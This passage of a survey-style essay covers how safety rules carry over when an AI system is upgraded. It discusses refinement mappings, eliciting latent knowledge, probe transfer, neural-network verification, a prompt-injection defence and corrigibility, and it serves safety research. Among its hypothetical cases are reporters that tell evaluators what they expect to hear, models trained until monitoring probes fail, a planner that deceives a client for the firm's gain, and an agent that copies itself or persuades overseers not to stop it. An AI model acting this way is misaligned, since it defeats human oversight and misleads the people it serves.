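Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of split in a term "model splintering". The rule now has several natural extensions that agree on all the old cases but disagree on new ones. For example, the law firm's old planner may have treated whoever pays the bill as the client. A new planner may distinguish the person who pays from the person the firm represents, who are different people when parents hire a lawyer for their son. A rule about "the client's secrets" then has two extensions, and one of them lets the parents read their son's file.

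*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests extending values by principles such as consistency, simplicity and analogy with other values. If several extensions remain, the AI should take a conservative mix of them. For a prohibition, the most conservative choice is the strict reading, which forbids whatever any extension forbids. This is safe in the corridor, but it can also forbid useful actions. On the strictest reading of the rule that client files must stay on the firm's computers, the planner must stay there too because of what it has learned from the files, so the firm can't send it out for repair.

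De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, so it doesn't cover an upgrade that gives the planner a new tool.

### Carrying a proof across

A map that gives only probabilities can't carry a proof from one model to another. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, study exact maps that can. Their setting is ordinary software, where engineers want to show that a detailed program implements a more abstract specification. A function $f$ from the new system's states to the old model's states is a refinement mapping if it meets these conditions:

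1. It leaves the externally visible part of each state unchanged.
2. It maps every starting state of the new system to a starting state of the old model.
3. It maps every step of the new system to a step of the old model, or to no change.

A fourth condition deals with liveness, and a pure safety rule doesn't need it.

To prove that safety carries over, let $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ be any run of the new system. By condition 2, $f(s_0)$ is a starting state of the old model. By condition 3, each $f(s_{i+1})$ is either the same as $f(s_i)$ or one old step away from it. So $f(s_0), f(s_1), f(s_2), \ldots$ is a possible run of the old model. If no run of the old model reaches a forbidden state, no $f(s_i)$ is forbidden, so the new system never enters a state that corresponds to a forbidden one.

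The conditions concern only single states and pairs of states, so the gate never has to check whole runs. It can also reuse the old safety proof.

Sometimes no such function exists even though the new system does nothing wrong. In one of Abadi and Lamport's examples, the specification describes a clock that counts upwards forever but shows only its last binary digit. A program that alternates between 0 and 1 looks the same from outside, but no function can recover the full count from one digit. Engineers can fix this by adding a history variable, which records past events without affecting what the program does. Other cases need a prophecy variable, which predicts future choices. Abadi and Lamport prove that, under three technical conditions, adding such variables to a correct implementation always makes a refinement mapping possible. For safety properties, engineers can always meet these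 conditions by writing the specifications properly.

The proof does not show whether $f$ means what the firm wants it to mean. Abadi and Lamport point out that one must first decide how to interpret the new system's visible states. If the specification requires a register to start at −3 and the program starts it at the bits 1111100, we can't tell whether the program is correct without knowing how those bits encode a number. They stand for −3 in one common encoding and −4 in another.

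The corridor has the same problem. New squares 1 and 2 must map to old squares 1 and 2, and new squares 4 and 5 to old squares 3 and 4, or the agent would skip a square in the old model. But new square 3 can map to either old square 2 or old square 3, and both mappings satisfy all the theorem's conditions. If it maps to old square 2, an agent that moves onto new square 3 provably never stands on old square 3, but if it maps to old square 3, the same move breaks the rule.

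The map has therefore become part of the specification, and an error in it can go unnoticed. In the example of the neural network that gradually loses the firm's contracts, an engineer might use a history variable to map each state of the network to the set of all documents it has trained on. Training steps would then correspond only to adding files, so the old proof would carry over even as the contracts disappeared. A better map would send each state to the set of documents that the network can still reproduce word for word. Training steps that destroy a contract would then correspond to deletions, and the gate would reject the network.

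Condition 1 gives some protection, but only for the part of the state that the firm has counted as visible. If that part includes the agent's replies to requests for documents, the bad map fails, because the old system would have returned the contract and the network doesn't.

### Who can certify the map?

The old system can check the three conditions if it has a formal description of both models and somebody supplies the proof. Because it checks a finished proof, it doesn't need the general trust in its successor that Löb's theorem makes difficult. But it can't judge whether a state of the network amounts to "the contract is still there", since it has never used that kind of storage. People know what the rule is for, but they may not understand the new states. The new system may understand its own states best, so the obvious solution is to ask it.

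*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why an AI's answers may be misleading. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence with the best-looking video. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks fine. The AI's internal model must represent the swap somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video so well.

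The designers therefore add a "reporter", an extra output that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The *direct translator* works out the answer from the AI's own model of what is happening. If that model records what is at every point in space, for example, the reporter finds the diamond and checks whether its position is inside the vault.
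- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the designers most need an honest answer. If the human labels contain mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Both the direct translator and the human simulator are such maps. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that a search that accepts any mapping may find the human simulator, which translates the observations correctly and then fills in everything else as a person would. De Blanc's criterion also rewards maps that get the sensors right, so it may have the same problem.

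For the law firm, the danger is greatest when the partners ask questions they can't check. Suppose they ask whether a letter to one client draws on another client's confidential file. The planner has blended everything it has read into one memory, and the letter mentions no names. A direct translator might answer yes, but a human simulator would answer no, because that is what a partner would conclude from reading the letter.

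Christiano and colleagues try several ways to produce training data that would separate the two reporters. One person could secretly plan a theft and label the video that another person has to judge, but a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would still pass. AI assistants could teach people new science, but the AI may learn useful things in training that would take far more effort to explain. People could also adopt whatever model predicts the videos best, but that model may contain nothing called "diamond", or it may use the word with a different meaning. Christiano and colleagues consider the second case possibly worse because people may not notice the change.

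Rewarding particular kinds of answer is no easier. One proposal was to favour reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find plausible, so its answers can vary a lot without becoming more honest.

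*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the problem. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training method that depends only on behaviour and has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of being honest. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn their pattern, every sufficiently capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

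The first result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that such training may fail, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internals or favour some kinds of solution over others. But it also understates the difficulty, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The agent could therefore be dishonest even if every concept translated perfectly. They note that with different variables it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

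*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that models already fail to report things they know. It proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, so that people can later ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. Again, the training data can't show whether the model generalises correctly from the evaluators it has seen to an ideal one.

Even with a perfect direct translator, an honest planner could tell the partners everything about new square 3 in the corridor, and they would still have to decide whether their rule covers it. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to clear cases, such as a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake. They set aside unclear ones, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.

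### Matching a description to the new model

The firm could also write its rule as a description that each new model has to match, so that it wouldn't need a map from old states to new ones. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes this for goals. The agent first learns a model of its environment. It then searches the model for structures that fit the designers' descriptions, which may include text, images or recordings, and computes its utility from those structures. In one example, the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. When the model changes, the agent matches the descriptions again, so an ontology shift needs no special treatment.

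In a small example from Hibbard, the environment has three true-or-false variables, and the agent can observe only two. Its goal is to choose an action that matches "the environment variable that is not observed". The two visible variables usually run through a repeating sequence of seven readings, and two variables alone could not record the position in that sequence. With enough data, the agent therefore very probably infers a third variable, and only that variable fits the description in its goal. The agent also has no reason to tamper with its sensors, because that would worsen its estimates of the hidden variable. Hibbard's main purpose was to prevent such tampering, which agents have an incentive to attempt if they value the observations themselves.

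So a description can pick out something that nobody observes directly, if every good model must include that thing to account for the data. But Hibbard acknowledges that a description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. If it matches nothing, his agent fails or keeps learning until it finds a match. A prohibition without a match would lapse unless the gate treated the missing match as grounds for rejection. If the description matches several things, we again have to choose between strict and lenient readings.

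The proposal also moves the risk to the matching procedure, which Hibbard assumes the designers have. If that procedure matches "client file" to the list of documents the network once trained on, the firm has made the same mistake as the engineer with the bad map.

### How well do concepts carry over in practice?

All these methods work better if the old and new systems divide up the world in similar ways, and two hypotheses suggest that they often will. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed, holds that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds will tend to find the same ones. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. Both describe broad tendencies, so they could be true in general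 and still fail for the one distinction a safety rule depends on.

Researchers can use linear probes to test the narrower claim that two models represent a concept in much the same way. A probe is a simple classifier that computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from a model's internal activations $x$, using weights $w$ and an offset $b$ learned in training. A firm could train a probe to detect harmful requests from one model's activations, then apply it to the next model. If the probe still works, the new model represents harmful requests in much the same way, at least in the features the probe measures.

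Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes trained on four base models still worked, unchanged, on their successors. Each base model had two successors, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The probes' training prompts included pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words alone didn't identify the unsafe prompts. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° between each base model and its successors. Tsatsos measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. The AUC of the unchanged probes shifted by between −0.011 and +0.027 on these prompts, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set.

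This is good news for upgrades that continue training the same network, and it agrees with earlier work. Tsatsos cites a 2025 study in which Shrivastava and Holtzman found that probes often transfer from base models to their instruction-tuned versions. But the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of one benchmark's harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful, and a faithful translation can preserve that mistake.

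Translating the rule is harder when the network is replaced with a different one, because the new network's activations may have a different number of coordinates. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested 30 ordered pairs drawn from six models in four families. For each pair, it ran 600 neutral sentences through both models, computed the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and used that rotation to map the old model's probe into the new model. The method used no labelled examples from the new model.

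The results depended on what the probe was detecting. The table gives the AUC for their simplest kind of probe, which follows the line between the average activations of the two classes.

| Property | Probe trained on the new model | Probe carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is unsafe | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| How difficult a maths problem is | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user | 0.78 | 0.71 |

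Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the last probe lost about a quarter of its useful signal. A more elaborate probe for the same property fell from 0.82 to 0.62. On the prompts the two models shared, nearly all of the simpler probe's loss arose because the models gave in to the user on different prompts. Translation seems to work much better for rules about what the system receives than for rules about what it will do, and many of the firm's rules are of the second kind.

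Repeated translation can also weaken the signal. When Alpman and Altun carried probes through an intermediate model, the typical result kept 95.7% to 99.9% of the signal that direct translation gave, depending on the task, but the worst chain kept only 47.1%. If every extra step lost 4.3% of the remaining signal, sixteen extra steps would leave about half. The firm can limit this loss by keeping a copy of the original model and translating directly from it each time.

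They also found that more flexible maps aligned the 600 sentences better than a pure rotation did, but transferred the probes less well because they distorted the directions that mattered. Optimising a map to fit the available data more closely may therefore make it a worse translation of the rule.

A probe that transfers also doesn't prove that the concept affects the new model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the direction that best detects a concept with the direction that best changes the model's behaviour. The two directions differed in all six combinations of model and concept at the main layer tested. A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. The same probe may therefore detect confidential material in two models even if different directions cause them to keep it confidential.

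All of this evidence concerns concepts that people already had and could label, so it can't show how often a rule will have to apply to a concept nobody has thought of. The evidence is also too imprecise for a proof. A probe with an AUC of 0.97 ranks about 3 in 100 pairs of prompts wrongly, so it can contribute to a test but can't support the induction over versions.

The tests also used models whose training did not involve the probes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained a model against a probe for harmfulness, and the model's activations shifted so that a fixed probe no longer caught harmful text. When the researchers kept updating the probe, it still worked, but its direction rotated by up to about 90°, at which point it had nothing in common with the original. A self-modifying agent that learns from the gate's verdicts could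 likewise end up training against any probe inside the gate. The firm would then have to retrain the probe on labelled examples after each upgrade, which a translation map was supposed to make unnecessary.

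## Can safety rules be written so that they do not depend on the system's concepts?

The law firm's filter recognises a client's name by its letters, so it needs no translation map, however often the firm replaces the planner behind it. A rule like this, which mentions only a system's inputs, outputs, permissions or resources, is an interface rule. Rules about code structure also need no translation map, and neither does Scrivens's ball, which refers only to distances between weights. If the firm could write all its safety rules this way, an ontology shift inside the planner would no longer affect the gate.

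### Five numbers in, five scores out

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 GB, then trained 45 small neural networks that could replace the table and fit in less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft, the direction $\theta$ to it, its relative heading $\psi$, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

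Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked these networks against ten rules. One of them covers an aircraft that is straight ahead and flying towards the system's own:

$$\left.\begin{aligned} &1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10\\ &v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960 \end{aligned}\right\} \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{other}})$$

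Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. On the right, $y_{\text{clear}}$ is the score for "clear of conflict" and $y_{\text{other}}$ stands for the other four scores. In words, the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and approaching head-on.

The formula refers only to the network's inputs and scores, not to anything in between. The same formula can therefore apply to a network that has learned a feature meaning "approaching aircraft" and to one that uses 300 features no engineer could name. Retraining a network changes its features but not the formula, so the verifier can check the new weights against the old rule.

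The check covers every input in the stated range. Each of a network's 300 units passes on its input if the input is positive, and outputs 0 otherwise. Once each unit is fixed to one of these two behaviors, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, too many to try. Reluplex therefore searches for a violation, an input in the range for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. It lets some units have inconsistent values, repairs them, and splits the problem into cases only when repeated repairs of a unit fail. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violation exists. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the limits it had derived often determined the behavior of all the others.

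Katz and colleagues proved the head-on rule for all 42 networks it applied to, in just under eight hours of computing. Another rule covered a single network. If the aircraft were well separated in altitude and the network had previously advised a weak left turn, it had to repeat that advice or report that all was clear. Katz and colleagues found an input that broke this rule and expected retraining to fix the problem. A further rule failed on 35 networks, but they judged the networks' behaviour acceptable and the rule too strict.

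So a rule can be checkable and still be the wrong rule, or cover very little. At the speeds in the head-on rule, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart would meet in less than a second, so the rule covers only a small part of what the networks do. None of the ten rules requires that aircraft following the advice avoid collisions. Katz and colleagues left proving that for future work because it requires a model of how aircraft move.

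### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such rules is NP-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Verifiers have still improved a lot. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest that included 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks and allowed 116 seconds for each. Some of these checks took days when researchers first ran them.

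The winning verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, proving the rule in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. It gave one incorrect answer. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Verifiers have bugs too, and eight of the thirteen entrants gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future contests to require verifiers to support each claim that a rule holds with a proof that others can check.

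The largest network in the contest had 138 million weights, about as many as GPT-2. But it classifies images, and its rules require only that its answer stay the same when certain pixels of a particular image change slightly. Language models are harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether small changes to GPT-2's numerical representation of a text could alter the next word or word fragment it predicts. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified that the prediction would stay the same in 20 of 50 samples. Even these results fall short of proof, since the method relied on a safety factor that the researchers had raised from 1.5 to 2 because the smaller one allowed false certificates. Keeping the next word stable is also a much simpler requirement than a rule such as "no letter reveals another client's secrets".

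The law firm could still verify a small network that screens what the planner writes. One set of problems in the contest involves verifying networks of about 4,000 weights that classify sentences for chatbots. One network has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, however the user phrases the question. The rule requires every point in a certain box to get the same label, where the box encloses several phrasings of one sentence. But the box is in a 30-dimensional space, and a separate language model converts each sentence into a point in that space. The rule therefore depends on the language model's concepts, even though it looks like an interface rule. If the firm upgrades the language model, the same sentences will be converted into different points, and the old boxes will no longer correspond to those phrasings.

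### Who chooses the basic terms?

Distance and speed were obvious terms for an aircraft, but there is no obvious list for an agent that reads mail, runs programs and hires other agents. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) divides the task of specifying an agent into three choices: a model of what the agent does, such as a log of events; a logic for stating rules about the log; and the basic terms the rules use.

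The first choice, which events to log, determines what a rule can detect. Suppose the log records only when the agent reads and sends mail, and a rule says that the agent may answer anyone whose message it has read. An agent can then read a message, leak a password and send its answer, and the log will show no violation because nobody defined leaking a password as an event. Barke and Murali suggest denying by default any action the rules don't allow, which at least makes the leak unauthorised.

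A log can also be ambiguous. Suppose a rule forbids agents from acquiring a resource that another agent hasn't released. An agent acquires a document for editing and hands it to a helper. One logging program records the release before the helper starts work, and another records it after the helper finishes. The same run obeys the rule in the first log and breaks it in the second, so the program that writes the log is part of the specification.

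Some of the basic terms in a safety rule have exact definitions, such as a sum of money or an address. Others need judgement. Barke and Murali's examples include "rotten food" for a cooking agent and "busy intersection" for a self-driving car. A language model can now evaluate such terms with little effort, but it can be wrong, and a rule that uses its answer depends on an AI system's concepts.

In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) has a human expert define the terms. The agents can only propose changes, and a central program accepts a change only if it preserves every rule. Suppose two agents share a budget of \$100,000, and one proposes to spend \$45,000 and the other \$60,000. Either purchase would fit the budget alone, but together they exceed it, so the central program rejects the second. Sterling proves that no proposal can break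 a rule, whichever agent makes it. The proof does not show that the rules are well written, and the system will enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one.

### More knowledge, the same authority

An expert's list of terms and rules will be incomplete, so an agent needs a way to extend it. In *SecureGARD*, Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let a system revise its information about actions without giving it permission to do more. They focus on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

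SecureGARD first checks each proposed action against a boundary derived from the user's request, the available tools and the origin of the data. It forbids any action outside the boundary and delays any action inside it that doesn't yet meet the necessary conditions. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the payroll file to Dora, and a malicious email contains a false address for her, labelled as already verified. Sending a file requires a verified recipient, and the email's label doesn't count as verification, so the agent waits and looks Dora up in the contact list. It finds a different address, and the system blocks the original action.

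The system can revise its knowledge of which actions require or bring about which conditions. A language model proposes revisions from past training runs, and the system accepts one only if it meets four tests:

1. Evidence from several independent tasks supports it.
2. It doesn't contradict the rest of the system's knowledge.
3. Every conclusion on a protected list still follows.
4. It agrees with a separate set of runs that the language model never saw.

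The third test is a small version of the induction over versions, with the protected list as the safety invariant. All revisions to the rules happen before deployment.

The results with the small language model GPT-4o-mini were as follows. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, SecureGARD | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SecureGARD |
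|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 27.3% | 0% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| ASB | 49.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 34.8% |
| AgentDyn | 50.0% | 0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |

The zeros are impressive, but they don't show that the boundary always holds. In 26 of 477 attacked runs on AgentDojo, the agent carried out an action that served the attacker's aim, although none of these attacks fully succeeded. Revisions can also delete knowledge. If one removed the requirement that recipients be verified, and that requirement wasn't on the protected list, the agent would gain no new authority but would use its existing authority less carefully. Xiong and colleagues tested only six protected conclusions.

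The more serious limit for an ontology shift is that revisions may use only a fixed vocabulary. SecureGARD can learn new relations between old concepts, but it can't add a concept. It also has to classify every new tool under an old type of action before its rules apply, and this classification is a small translation map. If it classified the firm's document-consuming neural network as "saving a file", the contracts would disappear as before.

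### What inputs and outputs leave out

Suppose two planners have read the same letters from the other side in a lawsuit, and both write to the client, "They will not settle." The first planner believes this. The second has concluded that an offer is coming, but that a longer case will earn the firm more. The inputs and outputs are identical, so an interface rule must allow both messages or block both, although only the second planner is deceiving the client. To tell them apart, a gate has to examine what each planner believes, and those beliefs are expressed in concepts that an upgrade can change.

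Harm raises a similar problem because it can depend on facts outside the system. A letter to a client's home may be harmless if the client opens it and dangerous if her violent husband does. If nothing the agent has read mentions the husband, the two cases look the same at the interface. Manipulation combines both problems, since it depends on why the planner chose its words and on how they affect the reader. Barke and Murali accept that many social harms have no formal definition. Privacy may have one, but whether an image is too graphic depends on the culture.

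De Blanc considered a similar solution for goals, which was to define them over percepts, the readings an agent gets from its sensors. Percepts stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes, so such a goal never loses its meaning. He rejected the idea because designers care about what happens in the environment, and any signal is only a proxy for that. An agent with such a goal may also prefer to manipulate the signal. The manipulation problem applies less to the firm's filter, which limits what the agent sends and doesn't reward it for seeing anything in particular. But the proxy problem applies fully, because the firm wants its clients' secrets kept, and names are only a proxy for secrets.

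Interface rules also work only if the interface stays the same. If an upgrade lets the agent make phone calls, a filter on outgoing mail won't cover them. The firm therefore has to forbid each new channel until someone has written rules for it.

### A model of the world outside the system

A gate that checks outcomes needs a model of what the system's outputs cause, and this model can be separate from the planner's. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes such a framework, with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People can write the world model and the specification in their own terms. The planner's concepts then don't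 matter, because the verifier only has to account for what the planner will do.

Tegmark and Omohundro had argued more generally in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that a proof doesn't weaken as the system it constrains becomes more intelligent, because even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. They want AI tools to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. They also want hardware that won't run anything without the required proof.

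Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that such proofs are about symbols. They apply to the physical world only with a model that matches it and accurate measurements of its starting state. Engineers can get close enough for a simple machine, but nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove a new molecule harmless. A superintelligence can't break a theorem, but it can act where the world differs from the theorem's model. This objection seems right about the hardest cases, such as a proof that a letter will never harm a client. It is much weaker against a proof that a program never opens a certain network connection, because the computer's designers built it to behave like its model.

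A partial answer to Dickson is to prove safety for several models at once. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, study controllers for machines such as cars and robots. Their safety claims have this form:

$$\textit{init} \rightarrow [(\textit{ctrl};\, \textit{plant})^*]\,\textit{safe}$$

The safety claim is that if the starting condition *init* holds, *safe* remains true no matter how often the controller acts (*ctrl*) and the world responds (*plant*). A set of differential equations describes the world's response. A verification-preserving model update takes such a claim with its proof and returns a changed claim with a new proof.

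For example, suppose a robot has a proof that it will never hit a stationary obstacle at the point $(x, y)$. One update lets the obstacle move in a circle by adding two differential equations for how $x$ and $y$ change. The update then changes the controller so that the robot stays clear of the whole circle, and adds steps about circular motion to the proof.

The robot starts with a set of models produced in this way, and takes only actions that are safe according to all of them. Whenever an observation contradicts a model, the robot discards that model. Fulton and Platzer prove that the robot is always safe if one of the original models is accurate. An accurate model never contradicts an observation, so the robot never discards it, and every action the robot takes is safe according to that model. In a simulation of cruise control, their method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while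 an earlier method had 204.

The assumption has weakened from "our model is right" to "one of our models is right", but Dickson's objection still applies. Adding more models makes the assumption more likely to hold but leaves the robot fewer permitted actions, and eventually no action may be safe according to all of them. The updates also preserve a proof only through changes that somebody anticipated. Position and collision keep their meanings when the obstacle starts to move, but nobody had written an update for the firm in which storing one document slowly erases another.

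The largest public effort in this area is the Safeguarded AI programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and originally directed by Dalrymple. The programme had planned to fund a team to develop the machine learning that the approach needs. ARIA (2025) says it cancelled the selection because it expected many of these capabilities to "come online soon by default". The programme put the effort into its software tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a later shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and lists Ammann, who wrote the revised plan, as the new director. According to ARIA, the programme is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove real software and hardware correct. Exact models exist in these areas, so the programme has moved towards the cases where Dickson's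 objection is weakest, although ARIA gave a different reason for its first change of plan.

### Judging forever by the old concepts

Another proposal lets the system build any new models, but requires it to always judge outcomes in its original ontology. The old rules keep their meaning because the system keeps the concepts they were written in. People may do something similar when they still care about friends and promises after learning that everything consists of particles.

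The difficulty is expressing the new model's predictions in the old concepts. Translating them state by state requires a translation map, which has all the problems described in the last section. Using the old model's own predictions instead avoids the need for a map, but the gate will then miss any outcomes that only the new model can predict.

The two models share their sensors, which suggests a compromise in which the new model predicts the sensor readings and the old model interprets them in its own terms. De Blanc's corridor shows how this can fail. The old model has four squares, the corridor really has five, and the rule is "never stand on square 3". If the agent takes two steps right from the left end, it reaches the middle square, which the old model identifies as square 3. If it takes two steps left from the right end, it reaches the same square, but the old model identifies it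 as square 2. The rule therefore forbids the agent from standing on the middle square when it comes from the left but allows it when it comes from the right.

The compromise also fails if the sensors can be fooled. In the example of the diamond in the vault, the new model may predict that an action will swap the diamond for a fake, but it passes only the predicted video to the old model. The fake looks like a diamond in the video, so the action passes the old model's check.

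This approach works better when a question has a reliable test at the interface, though someone still has to think to ask it. For example, the gate could have the new model predict the agent's reply to a request for each stored contract. If a predicted reply is garbled, the old model will classify that file as missing, even though it has no concept of neural networks.

### Making correction the invariant

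Another option is for the firm to require only that each successor let people correct it, without trying to list every harm in advance. The partners can then stop the agent and rewrite any rule that turns out to mean the wrong thing after an upgrade. Researchers call a system that accepts such correction corrigible.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) turns this into a formal design. The agent's utility has five separate parts:

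$$U = w_1 U_{\text{defer}} + w_2 U_{\text{switch}} + w_3 U_{\text{truth}} + w_4 U_{\text{impact}} + w_5 U_{\text{task}}$$

Nayebi divides an agent's utility into parts that reward, in order of priority, deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. Each part has so much more weight than the next that no gain in a lower part can make up for a loss in a higher one. A Gödel machine, by contrast, could accept a violation such as a leaked file in exchange for enough other reward. Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a simple game in which a person may switch it off. Another theorem limits the probability of a violation by agents that act over many steps and create other agents, even if they have learned each part of their utility with a small error. For an agent that an attacker may have altered arbitrarily,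 Nayebi shows that no algorithm can decide whether it will ever stop being corrigible, though checks over a limited period remain possible.

This invariant needs far fewer concepts than a list of harms, and the firm can state part of it as an interface rule. For example, the agent must halt within one second of receiving a stop message signed with the partners' cryptographic key. That rule still applies however the planner's reasoning changes, and a fixed program outside the planner can enforce it by cutting the power.

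The rest still depends on the system's concepts. "Telling the truth" has the same problem as the example of the two planners who wrote that the other side would not settle. "Little impact" needs a list of what counts as impact, and that list may not include erasing contracts from a network. Even "switched off" can have two meanings if the agent has started copies of itself on other computers, since it could apply to the original or to every copy. The signed message doesn't help if the agent has persuaded the partners not to send it, and no rule about keys and messages can detect this manipulation.

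Correction also comes too late when nobody notices the harm as it happens. The agent never resisted correction, and the partners would have stopped the network that was losing their contracts if they had known. But they found out only when a client asked for a contract from last year.
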